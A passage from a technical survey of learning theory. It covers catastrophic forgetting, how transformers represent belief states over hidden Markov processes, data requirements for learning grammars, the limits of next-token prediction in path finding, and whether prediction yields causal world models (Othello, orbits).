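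Their calculation uses the Franz-Parisi potential, which physicists devised to study glasses. One takes a typical state of one system as a fixed reference and calculates the free energy of a second system that is drawn towards it. In this case the reference m̃ is the student's solution to task 1, and the second system is the student learning task 2:

Φ = ⟨ ln ∫ dm exp(−β L₂(m, m̃)) ⟩.

The angle brackets average over solutions m̃ to task 1, and β controls how strictly the student minimises its loss. L₂ is the loss on task 2 plus a penalty for moving away from m̃. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small changes it is approximately

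Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̃ᵢ)² / (2(1 − m̃ᵢ²)).

The student's certainty about a weight thus plays the role of Fᵢ. The spring on a weight with m̃ = 0.9 is about five times as stiff as the spring on a weight with m̃ = 0. Li and colleagues show that elastic weight consolidation is a special case of their approach when successive solutions are close together and we keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

The theory predicts the error on both tasks from a few order parameters, and its predictions agreed well with simulations except near the transition to good generalisation. Reducing the penalty to a tenth of its value let the student learn task 2 from fewer examples but made it forget much more of task 1. No penalty could remove this trade-off, because a single perceptron cannot match two different teachers. If the teachers agree on 75% of their weights, a student that matches the second teacher exactly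 gives the wrong answer on 33% of inputs for task 1.

Li and colleagues also trained deep networks with binary weights this way, using the previous training step as the anchor, so the method works without information about when a task ends. These networks forgot less than ones trained with an earlier method inspired by synapses, both on digits followed by pictures of clothing and on five shufflings of the digits. But the calculation of the potential covers only the perceptron, so these experiments support the algorithm more than the theory. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* presents this work as a promising foundation but lists the exact mechanisms for reducing forgetting as unknown.

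### People and networks on the same task

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same task to test whether the two differ fundamentally in this respect, as most researchers had assumed until recently. Participants learned where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter location was the same angle from its summer location, for example 120 degrees clockwise. Participants did 120 trials with these plants (task A), then 120 trials with six new plants (task B), and were then retested on the first six without feedback about winter.

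The angle in task B was the same as in task A for 103 people, shifted by 30 degrees for 101 (the Near group) and by 180 degrees for another 101 (the Far group). Nobody told them that a new task had begun. Each person was matched with a two-layer linear network trained on the same sequence of trials.

A similar rule helped people start task B. Accuracy on the first winter trials held up better than in the Far group, by about 0.24 in the group with the same rule and about 0.18 in the Near group. A similar rule also caused more interference at the retest, when the probability of using rule B on the old plants was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group. This comparison excludes 21 people in the Near group and seven in the Far group who failed to learn task B. Including them would probably have narrowed the gap, because people who never learned rule B are unlikely to apply it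 later.

The networks showed a more extreme version of the same pattern. Those in the Near condition switched entirely to rule B, while those in the Far condition returned to rule A without interference. The differences in initial accuracy were about four times as large in the networks as in people. In the networks' hidden layers, similar rules shared the same few directions of activity, so learning the new rule overwrote the old one, whereas very different rules used separate directions. This fits the result from the small models, in which moderately similar tasks interfere most. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference, in both people's brains and a network, when the relevant dimensions of two tasks were similar but not identical.

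People also differed in how they learned. "Lumpers" applied one rule to all the plants. They learned task B faster and were better at predicting the winter location of a plant for which they had never received feedback, but they showed more interference. "Splitters" avoided interference and remembered the individual plants better, but transferred less. Holton and colleagues reproduced the lumper profile with networks in the rich regime and the splitter profile with networks in the lazy regime. A lazy network gives each plant its own nearly random pattern of activity. In a wide layer, these patterns are almost at right angles, so a correction for one plant hardly affects another. A rich network learns the shared rule, so it generalises well, but a change to that rule affects all the plants. It is still unclear whether a person who is a lumper in this task is also one in other situations.

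Neither replay nor synaptic consolidation explains on its own why the Near group confused the rules more than the Far group. But both could reduce interference overall, which might partly explain why people showed so much milder interference than the networks. The retest came after only a few hundred trials, so it does not test the long-term retention studied in the mouse experiments.

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, note that people learn several tasks well one after another but do worse when the tasks are mixed, while standard networks do the opposite. This is harder to reconcile with replay as the main explanation, because if the brain avoided forgetting mainly by mixing old and new experiences, one would expect mixed training to help. In their model, a signal for the current task switches on different hidden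 neurons, and a Hebbian rule learns this gating. The network's representations of the two tasks end up at right angles, so they do not interfere. The task signal changes slowly, so mixing the tasks blurs it. *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) reaches a similar explanation by modelling the prefrontal cortex. Holton and colleagues' participants had no cue except the new plants, so they may have had little basis for such gating.

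### Larger networks and language models

Several predictions of the small models also hold in larger networks. Deep image classifiers forget most when tasks are moderately similar, conflict between tasks predicts forgetting on standard sequences of image tasks, and Shan and colleagues cite reports that larger networks forget less. Most of these tests involve classification, where researchers can define each task and measure its similarity to others.

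Language models are harder to analyze because their abilities do not divide neatly into tasks. Simon and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that fine-tuning is close to lazy training. If so, the linear formulas should apply approximately, with the gradient of the model's output replacing the input direction. Fine-tuning would then do most damage to abilities whose gradients overlap with those of the new examples but which require different answers.

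By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting, because it strengthens successful answers that the model already produces some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards answers it would hardly ever have given. In the two-weight example, b would be smaller with reinforcement learning, and forgetting grows with the square of b. But forgetting also depends on the angle, and the small models give no reason for reinforcement learning to avoid the directions on which older abilities depend. To separate the two effects, one could fine-tune the same model both ways until it does equally well on the new task, then compare how far its outputs have moved and how much that movement overlaps with the gradients of the old abilities.

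## Next-token prediction on artificial languages

Before anyone fine-tunes a language model, it trains on a large body of text with a single task, which is to predict each token from the ones before it. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training lowers the average over all positions of

−log p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ).

If the model assigns the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69, and if it assigns 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal model has some loss, called the entropy.

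The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier ones. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts that contain proofs or plans. This does not show what a trained network represents. Researchers can't check that directly for English, because nobody knows the process that generates English text. Instead, they invent languages with known rules, train small transformers on them, and compare the networks' activity with the information an ideal predictor would need to track.

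### Tracking a hidden state

One such language has three symbols, A, B and C, and its generator is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. At each step the generator stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a symbol. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B and C 7.5% each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same proportions.

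An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can hold a belief state η, a row of three probabilities for the three hidden states. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. When the observer sees x, the belief state becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

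If the observer starts with no information and sees A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose B comes next. The generator may have changed state in between, which changes the probabilities to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Multiplying each by its state's probability of emitting B gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the sum gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If B had come first and A second, the result would be (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

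Every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different hidden state. Each symbol maps the triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it. With three possible symbols, there are three smaller triangles after the first symbol, three within each of those after the second, and so on, so the possible belief states form a fractal.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal in a four-layer transformer that represents each token with 64 numbers. For every possible input, they recorded the activity a in the last layer and calculated the correct belief state b. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and the vector c for which Wa + c came closest to b. The fractal appeared in a plane within the 64 dimensions. It also appeared when they fitted the regression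 to 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because in this language the belief state can be calculated from the correct next-symbol probabilities. The probability that the next symbol is A, for example, is 0.114 + 0.659η₁, and similar formulas hold for B and C. A better test needs a language in which different belief states lead to the same next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues used one made of three-bit blocks, each with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires knowing the first. Distances between the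 network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the complete belief state, and the regression recovered it only from all layers together.

A recurrent network would have to keep such distinctions, because it carries all its information from one step to the next in a single state. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so the proof does not directly apply to it. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly solves the task with the bits without any linear representation of the belief states. The task alone therefore does not require such a representation, though gradient descent tends to find one.

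The update rule works through the symbols one at a time, but attention processes them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets around this. Attention can add up a separate correction from each earlier symbol, so the closest it can come to the belief state at position d is

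π + Σₛ [P(state at d | symbol at s) − π],

where π is the belief state before any symbol. For the sequence AB this gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which cannot be a set of probabilities because it treats the two symbols as independent evidence. The layer of ordinary neurons after attention then moves the points close to the true belief states. The theory predicted a second, different fractal between the two steps, and Piotrowski and colleagues found it. It also predicted that attention to a symbol should decay with distance at the rate at which the hidden state loses its memory, and the trained weights matched this closely.

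A belief state over n hidden states has n − 1 dimensions, which for chess or English would be far more than any network has. A network might need far fewer if it tracked independent parts of the world separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes, each with three hidden states, into a single stream drawn from 432 symbols. Nothing in a symbol indicated its five components. Tracking all combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The networks' activity settled into about ten dimensions, and results were similar in networks that had 480 available. When the processes interacted so that tracking them separately lost information, the networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions only slowly.

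The evidence from natural text is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary text while pushing its activity along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A transformer with 110 million weights, trained only on this text, tracked the hidden state (the active direction) to some extent. A linear readout identified the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. However, the readout explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs, compared with 41% for a control network whose training text had jumped between directions at random. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognising the style of recent tokens, and only a small part from learning how the states follow one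 another. There is better evidence that the network represented the ring itself. Its average activities for the eight states fitted their true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, although the ring accounted for only 38% of the variation among those averages.

When a model is trained on real text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes and found 13 candidates. If such a shape encodes a belief, a position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed this test. Only one of them, apparently related to grammatical person, also had the expected effect when Levinson changed the activations. Even for that candidate, position did not predict better than single features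 in the interior of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### Learning from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Belief states explain a simple case of it. Suppose each training sequence records tosses of one coin, drawn from two equally common kinds that land heads 80% and 20% of the time. After three heads in a row, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the first kind, so the best prediction for the next toss is a 79% chance of heads. To predict well, a network has to infer from the prompt which kind of coin produced the tosses.

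*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) trained transformers on sequences from N such coins. With many coins, the loss fell as a power of the number of tosses in the prompt. In the limiting case where every bias is equally likely, the best estimate after h heads in n tosses is exactly (h + 1)/(n + 2), and its loss is roughly 1/(2n) higher than that of someone who knows the coin's bias. In-context learning requires no additional mechanism here, because it is part of predicting well whenever the training data come from many different sources. Jerpelea cites a similar result from Sarfati and others, who reported in 2026 that a pretrained large language model given random numbers from a bell curve tracks the curve's mean and variance and adapts when they change.

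Prompts more often contain questions with answers. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a common simplification, in which the prompt is a list of inputs and labels x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and the model has to label a final input x. Attention without the softmax can do this if the earlier inputs serve as keys, their labels as values and x as the query. Up to a constant, its output is

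Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is also the prediction of a linear regression after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, since that step sets the weights to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Suppose the hidden rule is "twice the first number minus the second". Given the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, the formula predicts 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5 for (3, 1), which is correct. If the examples are instead (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1, which are not at right angles, the step gives the weights (3, 1) instead of (2, −1), and the prediction is 10 instead of 5. Further layers could take further steps. The calculation shows that attention can learn from a prompt this way, but a large model may well use other methods.

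### How many examples a grammar needs

Belief states describe a network that has already learned the rules of its language. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied how much text a network needs to learn those rules. They used the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars with randomly chosen rules.

Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with s symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those in the same way, and the symbols after L rounds form the visible sentence. Each level has v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. No two hidden symbols can produce the same string. With s = 2 and L = 3, a sentence has eight visible symbols, and the network has to predict the last one from the other seven.

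If v = 32 and m = 8, the grammar allows 67 million sentences, so learning by counting whole sentences would be far too slow. A network can learn faster by using correlations. When two pairs of symbols come from the same parent, swapping one for the other doesn't affect the rest of the sentence, so both pairs have the same correlations with the last symbol. In English, "the cat" and "a dog" occur before similar words, which suggests that they are the same kind of phrase. A network can group the pairs that have the same correlations, treat each group as one hidden symbol, and repeat the procedure one level up.

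The higher levels are harder to find because they show up only in correlations between distant symbols. The last symbol shares a parent with its neighbour but only the top of the tree with the first symbol. If the nearest common ancestor of two symbols is ℓ levels up, their typical correlation is

C_ℓ ≈ √((1 − f)/(v³m^(2ℓ−1))), with f = m/v^(s−1).

In a training set of P sentences, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√(v²P). The real correlation stands out from these when P exceeds

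P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f).

In the example, the first level takes about 340 sentences, the second 22,000 and the third 1.4 million. Each further level multiplies the number by m², or 64, because it adds a random choice of rule on each of the two branches that lead to the symbols. A fourth level would take about 90 million sentences, still a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁵ that the grammar would then allow.

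Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such sentences. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted sizes. When a network saw only the last few symbols, its loss stopped falling at the step corresponding to that context length. In convolutional networks, they also replaced strings with others generated by the same hidden symbol. Once the training set passed P_ℓ, replacements at level ℓ no longer affected the deeper layers, so these layers had come to encode the hidden symbol regardless of which string it produced.

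The predictions hold only roughly, and the exact numbers depend on the architecture. No one has proved that gradient descent groups strings by their correlations. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) shows that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a stand-in for one level's rules, but from labelled sentences rather than next-token prediction. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends the theory to trees of varying shape and confirms its predictions in several architectures, but the theory still rests on a proposed algorithm. Whether learning happens in stages may also depend on the grammar. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports stages for dense grammars, in which each symbol has many rules. Quadrupling the vocabulary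 makes training take about four times as long for these grammars but only twice as long for sparse ones.

### From grammar to scaling exponents

The loss of language models falls approximately as a power of the amount of training data. Engineers measure the exponent by training models, since until recently no theory could predict it for real text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) kept the random hierarchy model's central idea, that more data make more distant correlations detectable, but dropped its grammar.

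Their theory needs two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Chance correlations in P tokens of text are of order P^(−1/2), so a model can make use of tokens up to a distance of about

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its remaining loss comes from what lies beyond. Inserting n* into the second power law gives

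loss − entropy ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, the usable context should be 3.7 times as long and the avoidable loss 35% lower. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so ten times as much text should lower the avoidable loss by 28%.

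Cagnetta and colleagues trained two common transformer designs from scratch, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. In a stricter test, they plotted the loss separately for each context length. These curves look very different, but they nearly coincide after rescaling with the measured β and γ, as the theory requires.

The theory has no adjustable parameters, but Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of their largest training runs, because nobody can count how often every long context occurs. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. It is less certain how far the result extends. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, while large models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at once. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations already decay differently beyond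 about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change with more data. The exponent also doesn't limit every learner, since convolutional networks can do better on the artificial grammars by applying the same weights at every position.

### A shortcut in path finding

In these languages, learning to use nearby symbols helps a network learn to use distant ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which learning the easy predictions hinders learning the hard one. Several paths lead outwards from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the start (the central node) and the goal (the end of one path). The network has to write out the path from start to goal.

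Suppose the two paths are 5 → 8 → 3 → 1 and 5 → 2 → 7 → 4, and the goal is 4. The answer is 5, 2, 7, 4. In training, the network predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes, which is called teacher forcing. To predict the 7, it is given 5 and 2 and only has to find the connection that starts at 2. It can predict the 4 the same way, by finding the connection that starts at 7. Only the 2 is hard to predict, because two connections start at 5. To choose between them, the network has to trace the path back from the goal, from 4 to 7 and from 7 to 2.

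Networks learn the lookup quickly, after which the later nodes contribute almost nothing to the loss and no longer help the network discover the path. The remaining error is on the first choice, and it gives very little guidance. Tracing a path back takes several lookups in a row, and if any of them is wrong, the final answer is no better than a guess. Five steps with ten candidate operations each give 100,000 combinations, and only one of them improves the loss.

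The experiments are consistent with this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, the networks found the right path about one time in d, no better than random guessing. Training for up to 500 passes through the data did not help, which makes a late jump of the kind seen in grokking unlikely. When given a wrong first node, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, away from the goal.

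This failure is different from the one critics commonly describe, in which small errors add up as a model writes. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake 87% of the time, but a program that checks and corrects each step could repair it. Such a program would have nothing to recover in path finding, because the network never learns the right first step.

Training on the reversed answer (4, 7, 2, 5) almost completely solved the problem, because every step is then a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier nodes during training. On some of the easier graphs, the network learned the whole path, beginning with the nodes nearest the goal, but in most cases it could not fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes this method as inconsistent.

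### Predicting several tokens at once

A less drastic change to training works more reliably. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Jianhao Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the correct earlier nodes in the training input but added output layers that predict later tokens from the same internal activity. After training, they used only the ordinary next-token output. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a network trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% accuracy with half a million examples, while ordinary training stayed at 50% regardless of the number of examples.

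They explain the difference with a two-layer attention network and an even smaller graph. Take the prompt

3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, 0 3,

which lists four connections, then the goal 0 and the start 3. The right first step is 6. In the solution that the network can learn, every position in the first layer copies the token before it. The position of the final 3 thereby receives the goal, 0. The second layer looks for the 0 in the list of connections and reads what the first layer copied there, which is 6.

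An output that predicts two tokens ahead has to produce the goal, which is always the second-to-last token of the prompt. This teaches the first layer to copy the preceding token, independently of the second layer, which can then learn to match the goal. With next-token prediction alone, the first layer's training signal has to pass through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. The correct next token is never the second-to-last token of the prompt, so gradient descent reduces attention to that position, even though the solution needs it. Jianhao Huang and colleagues proved both results for this simplified network, with the layers trained one after the other, and saw the same attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer.

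The architecture can compute the solution, since the same network solves the task after different training. Next-token prediction also rewards the solution, because the lowest possible loss requires the right first node. The failure therefore comes from the route that gradient descent takes towards that minimum, which depends on the combination of the objective, the order of the tokens and the initial state of the layers.

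Removing the shortcut only partly removes the difference between next-token and multi-token prediction. Jianhao Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, where no single lookup gives the next step. On these trees, next-token prediction improved with more data, but multi-token prediction usually remained ahead. The benefit varies greatly between tasks. On logic puzzles that require a consistent assignment of true and false, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token prediction to 87% with seven-token prediction. On puzzles that ask for a target number from given numbers and arithmetic operations, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

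The path-finding result applies to networks that must give the first step of the answer immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their task leaves out the intermediate steps that would make the first node easy to predict. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can trace the path back from the goal, one lookup at a time, and then copy it in order from start to goal.

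## Whether prediction gives a network causal knowledge and a world model

A network can predict what usually follows what without having learned why. In *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, Huang argues that language models are in this position. His argument has four steps:

1. Deep networks, including language models, learn statistical correlations in their training data.
2. Correlations do not determine causes.
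3. A network that has learned only correlations therefore cannot work out the effect of an intervention, and it has no model of the world behind the text.
4. A language model therefore does not know whether what it generates is true.

Huang leaves open whether deep learning can reason about causes, but he is more definite about language models, writing that the network "has not constructed a mental model of the world".

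### Seeing and doing

A barometer shows why the second step is right. Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days. The needle points to "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. A storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. A network receives 1,000 days of records of the needle and the storms, but not of the pressure:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
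| Needle low | 365 | 135 |
| Needle high | 85 | 415 |

The network can learn from this table that a storm follows a low needle 73% of the time and a high needle 17% of the time. Now someone opens the barometer and holds the needle at "low". The needle no longer depends on the pressure, so the chance of a storm is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, the same as on any other day. If z is the pressure, x the needle and y the storm, the two calculations are

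seeing: P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | z),
doing: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | z).

The table fits a second world equally well, where the needle itself causes storms. In that world, holding the needle at "low" would raise the chance of a storm to 73%. We could never tell the two worlds apart by recording more days in the same way. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a general theorem that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

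### Learning from other people's experiments

The first step is more doubtful, because text contains more than passive observations. The records might include a note that someone held the needle low on 100 days and counted 45 storms. A network that learns to predict this note is only predicting text, but the text describes an intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that data from an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

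One study tested how much a passive learner can get from recordings of an expert's experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the effect on the others, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating these recordings. In all of them, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to do its own experiments. It discovered the link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

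Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, the model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of these properties ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could solve games in which the third property did, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

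A network can therefore learn from prediction how to find causes. The barometer problem remains, because the agent had to intervene to learn each new set of links and failed when it could only observe. The agent also had an expert to imitate, and its worlds were tiny. Huang asks whether attention is sufficient to capture causal relationships in the training data. Attention was sufficient for five variables, but real causal systems can have thousands, some of which nobody has recorded.

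### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt assume that an agent copes with change and work out what it must have learned. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision that does not affect that environment. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The interventions include fixing a variable, shifting it by a set amount, and choosing at random between such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's decisions are optimal under all these interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of every variable that affects the outcome. The only exceptions are environments with finely tuned probabilities.

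The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an agent bets on whether there will be a storm, and wins the same amount for either correct answer. We tell it that a machine will force a storm with probability p, and that otherwise someone will hold the barometer's needle low. Betting on a storm is best if

p + (1 − p) P(storm | do(needle low)) > ½.

If the agent switches to betting on a storm when p passes 1/11, the unknown probability must be 0.45, which is its value if pressure causes both the needle reading and storms. If the needle caused storms, an optimal agent would bet on a storm even at p = 0.

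An agent whose decisions are slightly worse than optimal still yields an approximate causal model, though it may lack weak causal links. But the theorem also supports Huang's second step. If the training data do not determine the causes, no method of training on them can guarantee this kind of robustness.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. One can then calculate the probability P of each transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

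√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with P = 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if n = 11 and 0.07 if n = 101. The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and uses its first action to infer which one is easier to achieve. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

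The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. They also note that pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If two variables always change together within one time step, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until someone intervenes on one of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

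These theorems show that a good enough agent's behaviour contains a world model, but not that the agent uses one when it plans. They also assume that the agent is competent. Nobody has shown that a language model meets their conditions in the real world, where the number of possible interventions is enormous.

High reward on a single task is much weaker evidence of a world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents with a built-in network for predicting the effects of their actions, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum or balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents that saw only images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions were poor just a few steps ahead. In one design, TD-MPC2, other parts of the agent had learned which actions led to reward. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts and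 planned with the predictions alone, rewards on the pendulum and cart tasks dropped sharply. These results are compatible with the theorems, which require success at many goals and concern the whole agent's behaviour, not the component that engineers call its world model.

### A board inside a network

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they enclose. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, with no board or rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game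 that began with it from the training data, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained a second, small network to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the transformer's activity. It was wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% when reading from a transformer with random weights. A linear readout was wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear readout works if one labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

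Researchers may be able to read a board from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity until the readout showed a different state for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions averaged 2.68 when compared with the same moves. For boards that can never occur in a legal game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The internal board therefore affects the predictions, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

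The Othello result is strong evidence against the claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. It is weaker evidence about causal learning, because Othello has no hidden common causes. The moves are the actions that change the board, and the full list of moves determines its state.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network also relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples and checked its answers for other move sequences. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to sequences that lead to the same board, and 0.62 for distinguishing between different boards. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained network tended to confuse boards that allow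 the same next moves.

The random labels make this an unusual test, since few useful tasks depend arbitrarily on the exact board. On a more natural task, deciding which colour has more discs, previous training on Othello raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) still counts Othello networks as support for the idea that language models can form world models. Both sets of results can be right, because the network uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves but does not always use it to learn a new task. The evidence from belief states has a similar limit, since it shows what a network encodes but not whether the network will use that information in other tasks.

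### Orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. The predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program was given predictions from a simple method with access to the true positions, velocities and masses, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

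In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the coordinates were represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

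What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, researchers could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles Kepler's description of orbits. With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

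The reason is that two positions are enough to apply Newton's law directly. For a small time step Δt, and with the constant GM for the strength of the sun's pull,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun. Take GM = 1, Δt = 0.2 and a circular orbit on which the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

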